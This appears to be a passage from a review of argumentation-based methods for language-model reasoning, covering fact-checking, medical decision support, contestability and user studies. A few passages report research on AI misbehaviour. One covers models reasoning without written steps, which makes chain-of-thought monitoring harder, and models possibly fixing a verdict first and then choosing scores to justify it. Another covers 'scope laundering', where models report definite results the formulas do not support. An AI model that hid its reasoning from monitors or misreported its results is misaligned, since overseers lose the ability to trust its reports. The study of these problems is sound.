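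The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The three elaborate methods don't naturally produce numbers between 0 and 1, so Zhou and colleagues ranked each method's results and spread them evenly over that range. An argument's score therefore depended on how it compared with the others in the experiment, even if nearly all of them were good. The researchers acknowledge that this probably hurt the results. They also used small models and ran each configuration only once.

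### Training the scorer through the formula

Another option is to train a model to give scores that lead to correct verdicts. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, May 2026) describes such a system. It writes as many arguments as it finds applicable, scores them, and uses DF-QuAD to compute the claim's strength, always starting from 0.5. It labels the claim "true" if the final strength is at least 2/3, "false" if it is at most 1/3, and "uncertain" otherwise. The claim about Kepler, at 0.575, would count as uncertain.

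This third verdict covers two different situations. A claim ends at 0.5 if it has no arguments, and also if it has a supporter and an attacker at 0.9 each. A legal format like MONIR would record the first as "unknown" and the second as "conflicting". That difference is visible in the QBAF but not in the one-word verdict.

The scorer is a language model, Qwen3-8B, with a small extra network that outputs a number. Training starts by teaching this network to imitate the ratings that Qwen3-8B gives when asked. Then the program computes each training claim's strength from the scores and compares it with a target of 1 for true claims, 0.5 for uncertain ones and 0 for false ones. Because DF-QuAD is a simple formula, the program can use calculus to work out how much each score contributed to the error. In the Kepler example, raising the supporter's score by 0.01 would raise the claim's strength by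 0.005. With three supporters at 0.5 that together outweighed the attackers, raising one of them by 0.01 would add only 0.00125, because the other two already provide most of the combined support. The program adjusts the scorer accordingly, so nobody has to label individual arguments as strong or weak.

A separate process trains the argument writer by reinforcement learning. The writer produces two sets of arguments for each claim, and the scorer and DF-QuAD turn each set into a strength. A set earns 100 points if its strength is in the correct range, fewer points the further it is from that range, and −1,000 if the program can't read the output. Training makes the writer more likely to produce the higher-scoring set. The reward depends only on the verdict, so the writer could also earn it by leaving out good arguments for the losing side. Freedman and colleagues haven't yet asked people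 whether they prefer the arguments written before or after training.

They used two tests. The first has 750 claims, split almost equally among true, false and uncertain. The second, AVeriTeC, has 1,746 real-world claims, most of them false. The AVeriTeC score is the average of the accuracies on the three labels, so guessing would score about 33% on either test.

| Method | First test | AVeriTeC |
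|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no extra training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, every score fixed at 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, scores from asking the model | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained writer, scores from asking the model | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Trained scorer, version 1 | 67.7% | 46.0% |
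| Trained scorer, version 2 | 59.0% | 47.1% |
| Trained writer and trained scorer, version 1 | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Version 1 learned from arguments written by GPT-5. Version 2 learned from Qwen3-8B's own arguments and had extra training to rank arguments by quality and to give reworded arguments similar scores.

The best argumentative result was slightly ahead of the best direct method on the first test (67.7% against 65.9%) and slightly behind it on AVeriTeC (47.1% against 48.5%). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so it is fair to call the two approaches level. But these results come from different versions of the scorer, and version 2 did no better than untrained scoring on the first test. Version 1's gain over asking the model for scores is much clearer, at 9.2 points on the first test and 5.4 on AVeriTeC. Training the writer contributed little, and training both the writer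 and the scorer didn't help further.

When every score is 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments there are on each side. Two arguments for and one against give 0.625, a verdict of "uncertain", while three for and one against give 0.6875, a verdict of "true". Counting arguments this way reached 55.5% on the first test, only three points below the result with scores from the model, so the model's scores added little.

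Training improved the scorer's verdicts but made it worse at ranking arguments by quality. Freedman and colleagues tested the rankings on sets of arguments that GPT-5 had written from strongest to weakest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the untrained ratings achieved 0.878 and version 1 only 0.709. Giving version 1 the extra ranking training raised agreement to 0.921 but cut accuracy on the first test to 58.4%. When the researchers retrained the same scorer with quadratic energy, accuracy was 68.0%, so the loss may come from DF-QuAD or from chance rather than a real conflict between good rankings and good verdicts. Readers should still be careful about taking a score of 0.8 to mean "strong argument".

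The true and false claims in the first test come from StrategyClaim, while the uncertain ones come from a collection of controversial topics. A model may therefore do well partly by recognising what a controversial claim looks like, whichever method it uses. The results were also weaker with a different language model, Gemma 4 E4B, where the best trained scorers reached 51.7% and 40.4%, compared with 52.4% and 44.4% for direct answers.

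### Arguments from retrieved documents

When a language model writes arguments from memory, even plausible ones can rest on invented facts. Zhu and colleagues built ArgRAG, which takes its arguments from documents instead. It is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model.

ArgRAG retrieves five or ten passages, and a language model labels each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The program discards the irrelevant ones. The language model then lists which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other, and the program adds these relations in both directions. Every passage and the claim start with a strength of 0.5. Because the relations between passages can form loops, the program recalculates all the strengths with quadratic energy until they settle. If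 no passages are relevant, it asks the language model directly about the claim.

One test, PubHealth, pairs health claims with documents from Wikipedia. The other, RAGuard, pairs claims by American presidential candidates with Reddit discussions. Zhu and colleagues compared ArgRAG with a model that received no documents and with four other methods that used them: ordinary RAG, ordinary RAG with an instruction to ignore irrelevant passages, a method that asks for an explanation and a trust score, and the same method with a chain of thought.

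| Test and model | No documents | Best of the other four | ArgRAG, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 75.6% | 83.8% |
| PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8% | 67.0% | 89.8% |
| RAGuard, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | 77.1% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.5% | 73.7% | 80.4% |

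The other methods nearly always did worse than using no documents at all, because irrelevant or contradictory passages misled the models. They are therefore easy to beat, and the first column is a fairer comparison. ArgRAG's lead over it ranges from 1.2 to 7.9 points. These are some of the best results for any argumentative system, but weighing arguments may not account for all of the gain. ArgRAG also discards irrelevant passages before reaching a verdict and uses the model's own knowledge when none are left, and either step could help without a QBAF.

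Zhu and colleagues tested some of the parts separately. Accuracy fell when they ignored the relations between passages, especially on RAGuard. It also fell when they replaced the base scores of 0.5 with the search engine's relevance scores, presumably because a passage can match a claim's wording closely and still be wrong. Switching between quadratic energy, DF-QuAD and a third formula made little difference.

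Relations between passages can give too much weight to sources that copy each other. A claim that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.60 with one supporting passage and to 0.75 with two unconnected ones. If the language model also marks the two passages as supporting each other, each passage rises to about 0.65 and the claim to 0.81. This is reasonable for two separate studies with the same result. But two Reddit posts that repeat one rumour would probably get the same label, so the rumour would count for more than two independent pieces of evidence. Farrugia and Dingli's system avoids this by using only the most trusted fact on each side.

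### Arguments from several models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, because different models may produce different arguments. Each model generates up to three arguments and determines how many support the claim and how many oppose it. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rates every argument for relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict from all the arguments together. In another version, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim itself.

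The baselines include a majority vote of the three small models, a vote of three separate ArgLLMs, and GPT-4o mini on its own.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of the three models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| Vote of three ArgLLMs, neutral claim | 68.3% | 66.1% | 56.8% |
| MArgE, neutral claim | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
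| Vote of three ArgLLMs, rated claim | 82.3% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| MArgE, rated claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

(The figures are for depth 1, except in the last row, which is for depth 2.)

Pooling the arguments worked better than taking a vote among three ArgLLMs. A pooled QBAF preserves the difference between a narrow verdict and a clear one, which a vote discards. But rating the claim mattered far more, raising accuracy by an average of 13.3 points. When the claim started with a neutral score, MArgE was much less accurate than GPT-4o mini alone, even though GPT-4o mini had scored every argument. When the claim was rated, MArgE was more accurate than GPT-4o mini by 3.5 points on the first test and 1.0 on the second, but less accurate by 2.7 on the third, an average gain of 0.6. As in the first ArgLLM experiment, most of the accuracy comes from rating the claim directly.

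Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a debate, in which two small models argue opposite sides and GPT-4o mini picks the winner. The debates' accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first and which side it took. With Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% over four arrangements, while MArgE with the same two models scored 81.8% at depth 1. DF-QuAD gives the same result whatever order the arguments come in, which removes this source of error. But MArgE required GPT-4o mini to read about eight times as much text, because it rated each argument in a separate request. Ng and colleagues estimate that rating several arguments at once would cut the text by 70%, perhaps with a slight loss of accuracy.

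Combining models makes repeated arguments more likely. MArgE can merge arguments from different models if a program that compares meanings rates them as similar enough. On average, merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The drop could mean that agreement between models is useful evidence, or that the program merged arguments that were different.

*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) defines a merging procedure more precisely and applies it to forecasting. Two arguments merge only if their similarity is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and both attack, or both support, the same argument (or arguments that have already merged). The merged argument takes either the average or the highest of their base scores.

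Their worked example shows how much this can matter. Two agents assess the same claim, which starts at 0.5. The first has an attacker at 0.2 and a supporter at 0.8. The second has an attacker at 0.7 and a supporter at 0.4, and two further arguments, at 0.3 and 0.1, back up its attacker. The two attackers make the same point, and so do the two arguments behind the second one. Applying DF-QuAD gives:

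| Treatment of the repeated points | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| Keep them separate | 0.516 |
| Merge and take the highest score | 0.545 |
| Merge and take the average | 0.660 |

Averaging weakens the attack most, because the first agent's low score pulls down the second agent's high one. This makes sense if the agents disagree about how good a point is, but less sense if one agent expressed the point badly, since a poor version of an argument then lowers the score of a good one. In the experiments, averaging was usually more accurate than taking the highest score.

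Gorur and colleagues tested six models on 2,923 claims from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus, both forecasting sites. Some agents wrote arguments from memory, while others first received summaries of New York Times or Guardian articles published before the question closed. News usually helped on Metaculus. For example, it raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 68% to 81% at depth 1 with a neutral claim. The effect on Good Judgment Open was mixed.

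The evidence for combining agents is weaker. Pairs often beat one of their members and sometimes both, but a strong agent could also do worse when paired with a weaker one. At depth 1 with a neutral claim, Llama 3 alone was right on 81% of the Metaculus questions, but Llama 3 paired with Mixtral was right on 66%, the same as Mixtral alone. In every published case, Llama 3's depth-1 pairings with Mixtral, Mistral and Gemma 2 on Metaculus matched the partner's own accuracy to the percentage point, with or without news and under both merging rules. That is hard to explain if Llama 3's arguments were affecting the verdicts.

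The main comparison is also between single argumentative agents and combinations of them, so it doesn't show whether either beats simply asking the model for a prediction. Accuracy is a rough measure for forecasts because it treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%.

Adding agents helps little unless they contribute new information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting agents given identical evidence follow each other instead of revising their views independently, and do little better than a single agent. Similarly, Gorur and colleagues found the largest gains when agents had different sources, such as the New York Times for one and the Guardian for another. These gains were mostly at depth 1. At depth 2, combining the two newspapers often lowered accuracy, which they attribute to irrelevant arguments in the second layer.

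## Inspecting and correcting the reasoning

Most argumentative systems are only about as accurate as asking the model directly, so the case for using them depends largely on whether people can use the graph to understand and correct verdicts.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Freedman and colleagues compare a QBAF to a decision tree, a program that reaches its result by answering a series of simple questions. The questions explain the result because the program does nothing else. Likewise, the claim about Kepler was judged true because its supporter scored 0.85 and its attacker 0.70, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Anything else the model has learned about Kepler can affect the verdict only through the graph. The explanation is therefore faithful by construction, but only for the step from scored arguments to verdict.

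The earlier steps remain opaque. The graph doesn't show why the model argued from missing records, or why it gave that argument 0.70 rather than 0.90. A decision tree for loans starts from facts that somebody can look up, such as the applicant's income, whereas an ArgLLM starts from sentences and numbers that a neural network produced. If the network had learned a prejudice, it might score an argument slightly lower when the argument favoured one group of people rather than another, and the graph would show the lower score without the reason for it.

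Defenders can reply that decision trees have the same limitation. Nobody can tell from a tree why training set the income threshold at £30,000 rather than £28,000, but an applicant can still see that the threshold decided the case and argue that it is too high. Similarly, a user can object that the argument about missing records is weak without knowing why the model rated it highly. This is a good reply when the user can judge the argument independently. It is much weaker when a patient reads that an argument about a drug trial scored 0.7, because the patient can only trust whatever produced the score.

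Models can also do more and more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, found that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, so this ability will probably keep growing.

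These findings partly support the defenders. If a model can work out an answer without writing anything down, its chain of thought is weaker evidence of how it got there, whereas an ArgLLM's verdict is still calculated from the graph. But the same ability makes it easier for the model to settle on a verdict first and then choose scores that produce it. With a neutral claim and one argument on each side, it only has to give the higher score to the side it has chosen. The graph would then accurately show how the scores produced the verdict, even though the model had reached that verdict before assigning them. Freedman and colleagues didn't test whether models do this.

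### Changing one score

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make a verdict contestable. Both depend on whether an argument ultimately helps or hurts the claim. An argument is *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd. An argument that supports the claim is therefore pro, one that attacks it is con, and one that attacks an attacking argument is pro.

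1. *Base score contestability*: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never increases it.
2. *Argument relation contestability*: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. In one of their examples, the system wrongly judged a claim false. A user noticed that the attacking argument relied on a fallacy and cut its score from 0.9 to 0.5, and the verdict changed to true. If the claim starts at 0.5 and its supporter has a score of, say, 0.7, the calculation is:

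```
before:  0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)        =  0.40   false
after:   0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.5)  =  0.60   true
```

The same correction can fail in the more accurate version of the system, where the model also rates the claim itself. If the model had rated this claim at 0.2, the correction would raise the claim's final strength from 0.16 to 0.36, and the system would still judge it false. To change the verdict, the user would have to lower the attacking argument's score below 0.325 or change the claim's own rating, which comes with no argument the user could dispute.

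"Never lowers" also allows for no effect. Suppose a neutral claim has a supporter at 0.6 and an attacker at 1, so its strength under DF-QuAD is 0.30. Adding a second attacker at 0.9 changes nothing, because the first already brings the combined attack to its maximum. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of both properties, and under it the second attacker would lower the claim's strength from 0.43 to 0.19.

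The guarantees cover which way a change moves the verdict, not whether the change is justified. Lowering the score of a sound argument moves the verdict just as reliably as lowering the score of a flawed one. Still, a chatbot is less predictable, because a user who objects in conversation can't know in advance whether the model will ignore the objection, accept it or change something unrelated.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web tool for making such changes. Its example claim is that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, which the tool displays with six arguments in two layers. Every argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker. Users can upload PDFs for the model to draw on when it writes the arguments. They can also type information into a chat, and the tool turns it into an attack on an argument or support for one.

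The chat is convenient, but it puts a language model between the user's objection and the graph. The guarantees then apply to the argument the tool added, which may not be the one the user meant. ABDA-NL handles this better by showing users its version of a new rule before applying it. ArgLLM-App also lets users choose among three formulas, which can give different verdicts on the same arguments, so a user who dislikes a verdict could try another formula. An organisation that used the tool for real decisions would need to commit to one formula in advance.

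### Working backwards from the desired result

A user with a slider has to guess which change will matter. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) start with the strength that someone wants an argument to have and look for changes that would produce it. In their graphs, every attack and support has a weight from 0 to 1 that multiplies the strength it passes on. In a graph that rates films, for example, an argument's base score might reflect what reviewers thought of an actor, while a weight reflects how much a viewer cares about acting.

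Their method finds suitable weights by trial and adjustment:

1. Increase one weight by 0.00001 and recalculate the final strength, to see how sensitive it is to that weight. Restore the weight and repeat for all the others.
2. Move every weight in the direction that brings the strength closer to the target, with larger moves for the more influential weights.
3. Repeat both steps until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

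Some target strengths are impossible. An argument is strongest when every support in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It is weakest when its direct attacks have a weight of 1, its direct supports have a weight of 0, and the remaining weights make its attackers as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that, in graphs without loops, each strength between these limits can be produced by some set of weights.

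The limits can be informative. In the paper's example, a film has a strength of 0.827 and a viewer thinks it deserves 0.3. Yin and colleagues present this as a case for adjusting the weights, but by their own figures no adjustment can lower the strength that far. The film's acting and themes support it with strengths of only 0.168 and 0.125, and its writing attacks it with a strength of 0.020. Setting the weight of acting to zero lowers the film's strength to 0.802. Under the formula they use, ignoring the themes as well and giving the writing full weight would still leave it above 0.77. The viewer must therefore disagree with the film's base score.

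Yin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated graphs. In the experiment modelled on recommendation systems, the graphs had 10 to 100 arguments, and the target was always halfway between the two limits. The method reached the target every time, in less than 1.5 seconds on average. This shows that the search works, but it reaches whatever score someone requests, whether or not that score is right. Many different sets of weights may give the same result, and the set it finds need not match anything the user believes. Like the loops that add premises until a proof succeeds, the method can reach the desired conclusion without giving a reason to accept it. It would be safer to show people which changes would reverse a verdict and ask whether they would accept any of those changes on other grounds.

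### One correction for many patients

Changing a score in an ArgLLM affects only one verdict, so if the system makes the same mistake about the next patient, somebody has to correct it again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, March 2026) introduces ArgEval, which builds its graphs once and reuses them. The paper applies ArgEval to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

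A language model first listed the treatments mentioned in four clinical guidelines. From the 179 entries, the researchers kept nine single treatments that at least three of the guidelines cover. For each treatment, a language model wrote a general graph of arguments for and against, gave the arguments base scores, and stated when each one applies. One argument against surgery, for instance, applies only if the tumour involves brain areas that control functions such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of how well people manage daily life.

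A language model extracts the relevant facts from a patient's description. Fixed code then removes from the general graph every argument whose condition these facts don't meet, along with any replies to it, and DF-QuAD computes a score for the treatment from the remaining arguments. An edit to the general graph therefore affects every later patient to whom the edited argument applies, which Dejl and colleagues call global contestability.

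The test of ArgEval used 360 short patient descriptions, covering every combination of four ages, three states of a genetic marker, five levels of daily functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. For each patient, an algorithm labelled each of nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which gave 3,240 labels. An oncologist helped with the algorithm's rules and reviewed them. The match rate is the share of ArgEval's scores that agree with these labels.

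The comparison included the plain model and an adapted ArgLLM. The plain model read the guideline passages and the patient's description and scored each treatment. The adapted ArgLLM wrote a new graph for every patient and treatment. The cost depends largely on the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads or writes.

| Method | Match rate, gpt-oss-20b | Tokens (millions) | Match rate, Qwen3-30B | Tokens (millions) |
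|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.878 | 23.5 | 0.863 | 23.3 |
| Adapted ArgLLM, four versions | 0.843–0.868 | 100–119 | 0.822–0.862 | 100–122 |
| ArgEval, eight versions | 0.443–0.849 | 1.8–6.8 | 0.628–0.882 | 1.6–4.7 |

ArgEval is much cheaper because the model reads the guidelines once and then only extracts facts from each description. The figures include building the graphs but not compiling the list of treatments, which all the methods shared. At its best, ArgEval was also as accurate as the plain model.

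It is hard to know in advance which version will perform well. The versions differed in whether the graph had one or two layers, whether the model rated the treatment or the treatment started at a neutral 0.5, and whether the model received a template of medical questions to guide its arguments. The best version with Qwen3-30B used two layers, a neutral start and the template, and reached a match rate of 0.882. The same settings scored only 0.701 with gpt-oss-20b. With a neutral start, the template helped gpt-oss-20b with one layer and hurt it with two, while the reverse was true for Qwen3-30B. When the model rated the treatment, the template raised the match rate every time. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the results vary so much because any flaw in a general graph affects every patient. A hospital would need a good set of labelled cases to choose between versions, which reduces the appeal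 of a system that builds itself from guidelines.

The match rate also favors undecided scores. A "recommended" label matches scores from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" matches 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" matches 0 to 0.5. If the endpoints count, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every label. ArgEval returns 0.5 whenever a treatment starts there and no argument applies, which may partly explain why versions with a neutral start mostly did better. Dejl and colleagues offer another explanation, that a treatment with a high initial rating may still be wrong for a particular patient. They also report how well the scores rank the treatments for each patient, a measure on which it is harder to do well by giving middling scores.

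### What the correction study shows

To test global contestability, Dejl and colleagues examined what a version of ArgEval with a middling match rate of 0.801 recommended for one elderly patient. It correctly favoured a short course of radiotherapy totalling 40 gray. But it also ranked two unsuitable treatments, a longer course of 60 gray and surgery, above a suitable chemotherapy drug.

In the graph for the longer course, two attacking arguments contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better with the shorter one. They were outweighed by four supporting arguments that the longer course suits patients who are otherwise in good condition. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5.

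The graph for surgery also had the correct conditions for not operating. The error occurred when the language model extracted the facts and failed to identify that those conditions apply to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract, and the score for surgery fell substantially.

With these changes, the match rate over all 360 patients rose from 0.801 to 0.878, or about 250 more matching labels. The plain model's rate is also 0.878 after rounding, a difference of three labels out of 3,240. On the ranking measure, where 1 is perfect, ArgEval's score rose from 0.965 to 0.978, compared with 0.958 for the plain model.

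This is an impressive result for edits prompted by one patient, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers chose the version, the patient and the edits. The 360 patients are combinations of very few properties, so a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus and half are aged 75 or 85. A correction for one patient will therefore carry over to far more of the others than it would in a real clinic, where patients differ in hundreds of ways. The labels also come from a short list of rules, so the study measures how closely edits can bring ArgEval to those rules. Running the rules directly would match every label.

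The two edits also differ in how their effects can be established. A proof gives the direction of the effect of changing a score, but the effect of rewording a description has to be tested because it changes the language model's input. Dejl and colleagues tested their rewording, but any further rewording will need its own test.

### Do people catch more mistakes?

All of this helps only if people can find the faulty argument, and the papers on ArgLLMs, ArgLLM-App, ArgEval and the search for suitable weights report no tests with users. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies of ArgEval to future work.

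*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower question of whether people read reasons more critically as a graph than as text, in an online experiment with 204 people. About half worked on word puzzles, such as deducing the order of seven objects, and the rest on visual puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. For each question, participants gave an answer, read reasons written by GPT-5.4, and could then change their answer. Some saw the reasons as a graph of supports and objections, with short labels that expanded into full sentences. Others saw the same sentences as text with headings and bullet points. For 5 of the 15 questions, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for a wrong answer.

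On word puzzles, people who saw the graph followed the wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often and replaced the wrong answer with the right one 13 points more often. The differences grew to 20 and 18 points on the harder questions and disappeared on the easy one. Each person saw only five faulty explanations, so a 14-point difference means the graph prevented less than one mistake per person on average.

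On visual puzzles, the graph made people perform worse. They corrected wrong answers 23 points less often and rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often. They also spent less time on each question, 28 seconds compared with 37 for text. Wang and colleagues think the graph made people feel they understood the reasoning without actually checking it, because its nodes described the shapes in words that people had to relate back to the picture.

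People were more satisfied with the graph for visual puzzles, where it misled them, and less satisfied with it for word puzzles, where it helped. Choosing a format by user satisfaction would have meant picking the worse one both times. Users' praise for an argument graph is therefore poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

The word puzzles are closer to the arguments in a QBAF, so the result is mildly encouraging. But a careful reader can prove that a step in a puzzle about seven objects is wrong, whereas a weak argument about treatment may contain no such error, and the reader has to judge how much it should count. Graphionale's graphs also had no scores and didn't compute anything. The model wrote them to rationalise an answer it had been given in advance, though people still found them useful for spotting mistakes. Participants could only read the graphs, and Wang and colleagues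 name editing as future work.

Size is another concern. One person who helped design Graphionale asked for three or four layers with three to five nodes in each, whereas ArgLLM-App allows up to 73 arguments, each with a slider. The benefit with word puzzles was also concentrated among participants who said they enjoy demanding thinking, though Wang and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. With a graph, these participants were less likely to accept wrong reasoning but also more likely to reject correct reasoning.

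That second tendency would matter a great deal for editing. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases and its users repair half of the wrong verdicts. If they also spoil one in eight of the correct ones, they gain nothing. At 88% accuracy, spoiling about one in 15 cancels the same rate of repair. Users have to edit more carefully as the system becomes more accurate, so a useful study would count both the mistakes they fix and the ones they introduce.

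### Who may change the reasons

An edit to a shared graph can also go wrong for somebody the editor never sees. Suppose a graph for some drug has a supporter at 0.8 for patients in good general condition, an attacker at 0.7 for patients over 70, and an attacker at 0.6 for patients with kidney disease. The drug starts at 0.5, and the system recommends it above that. A doctor thinks it is wrong for a fit 80-year-old, and there are two easy ways to get that result:

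| Edit | Fit 80-year-old | Fit 50-year-old with kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lower the supporter to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Raise the objection about age to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Both edits fix the doctor's case, and both satisfy the contestability properties. But the first also withdraws the drug from the younger patient, whose recommendation the doctor hadn't disputed. In the correction study, Dejl and colleagues made both kinds of change at once. They report the net improvement but not how many correct recommendations became wrong.

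One precaution is to prefer the edit with the narrowest condition. Another is to rerun past cases before an edit takes effect and show the editor every verdict it would change, much as ARc lets users test a policy model against answers they have already approved. The rerun catches only errors that resemble an earlier case, and someone still has to decide whether each changed verdict is an improvement.

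People also differ in what they are entitled to change. A patient knows best whether she has refused a treatment and can correct that fact in her own case, but that doesn't entitle her to rewrite an argument that will affect other patients. A doctor may know that an argument is out of date, but the hospital remains responsible for what the shared graph recommends. ArgEval's design lets users edit the list of treatments, the general graphs, the definitions of the facts and the facts of a case, without distinguishing between these roles. ArgLLM-App has only one user at a time, so the question doesn't arise.

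The problem is more pressing when the person editing the scores has a stake in the verdict. A loan applicant could move sliders until the answer is yes, and the method of Yin and colleagues would automate this. A log of every change, with the editor's name and reason, would at least let a reviewer see that the verdict came from the applicant's numbers. The reviewer would still need a standard for judging those numbers, and there is no obvious one for base scores. Freedman and colleagues call the strength of an argument quite subjective and expect people's ratings of the same argument to vary widely. Two oncologists may agree on every fact about a patient and still score the same objection at 0.6 and 0.8. If they share a graph, the hospital has to decide whose score to use for the next patient.

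## Giving the model formal structure while it keeps the decision

When a symbolic layer only advises, the language model receives rules, formulas, argument patterns or questions as input, and its output is the final decision. Suppose the input contains Ryanair's two refund rules in formal notation and states that the denied-boarding rule takes priority. A solver given the same rules must derive that a passenger whom staff turned away is eligible for a refund. The model will probably give the same answer, but nothing in the system prevents it from citing both rules and still writing "not eligible".

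In return, the system tolerates bad formulas. The model can fill in a rule that the translation left out, and it can answer even when a syntax error in the formulas would stop a solver.

That tolerance explains part of a result from the contract study by Wang and colleagues, in which all five models judged more accurately from their own formulas than the solver did. The solver received the formulas as program code. After three rounds of repair, Llama 3.1's code was still unusable for 28.7% of the items and DeepSeek-V3.2's for 23.6%, and each of these items counted as an error for the solver. On the items where Llama's code ran, the solver was right about 59% of the time, and Llama's own accuracy over all items was also about 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code always ran, so something else must explain why the model was 8.5 points more accurate than the solver.

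Whether the formulas helped the models themselves is less clear:

| Model | Plain instructions | With its own formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% |

The formulas made every model stricter. Models wrongly marked a conclusion as following from a silent contract on 3% to 19% of the items, down from 12% to 30%. DeepSeek overcorrected, marking a valid conclusion as undecided on 26.2% of the items, up from 9.8%.

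Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model reported a definite result as though it had run the formulas, when running them gives "undecided", which they call scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when unusable code is excluded. They suggest that the solver should look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would give a definite answer, and that a lawyer should then accept or reject them.

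### Questions that come with an argument

The material can also be a list of questions. The philosopher Douglas Walton and others have catalogued about sixty argumentation schemes, common patterns of everyday argument such as reasoning by analogy or from cause to effect. Such arguments are defeasible, and each scheme comes with critical questions about where they tend to fail.

One scheme is the argument from expert opinion:

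```
Premise:     E is an expert in field F.
Premise:     E says that A, and A belongs to field F.
Conclusion:  A is probably true.
```

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, illustrate it with a Dr. Smith, who says that people don't need sunscreen in May. Somebody concludes that you can do without it today. Their critical questions fit the three kinds of attack that an argumentation framework can contain:

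| Critical question | What an unfavourable answer does |
|---|---|
| Is skin care Smith's field? | Undercuts the inference, since a dentist's word carries little weight here |
| Is he trustworthy and unbiased? | Undercuts the inference |
| What exactly did he say, and can anyone check it? | Undermines the premise that he said it |
| Do other skin specialists agree? | May supply a rebuttal from equally good sources |
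| Does the claim fit the evidence about the sun in May? | May supply a direct rebuttal |

A symbolic layer would turn each unfavourable answer into an attacking argument and compute whether the original argument survives. When the questions serve only as a prompt, the model answers them and then writes a verdict that need not follow from its answers. For example, it could establish that Smith is a dentist and still advise you not to bring sunscreen.

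*TRACE* (2026), a design for auditing the decisions of AI agents, combines the two approaches. If a formal check exists for a critical question, its result is the verdict. Otherwise the answer to the question is the verdict, as it is for most of the catalogue. Practical reasoning, the scheme closest to everyday argument about norms, shows why. In an example from *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024), someone argues that the government ought to raise the minimum wage because this would make the economy fairer. The critical questions are about conflicting goals, better means and side effects, and no short program can list all of those.

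Researchers can also ask a model the critical questions themselves. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes a test in which a model gives a moral argument, answers the critical questions for its argument scheme, and is scored on its answers. The test should penalise a model that never concedes a point as much as one that keeps hedging, because neither engages with the argument.

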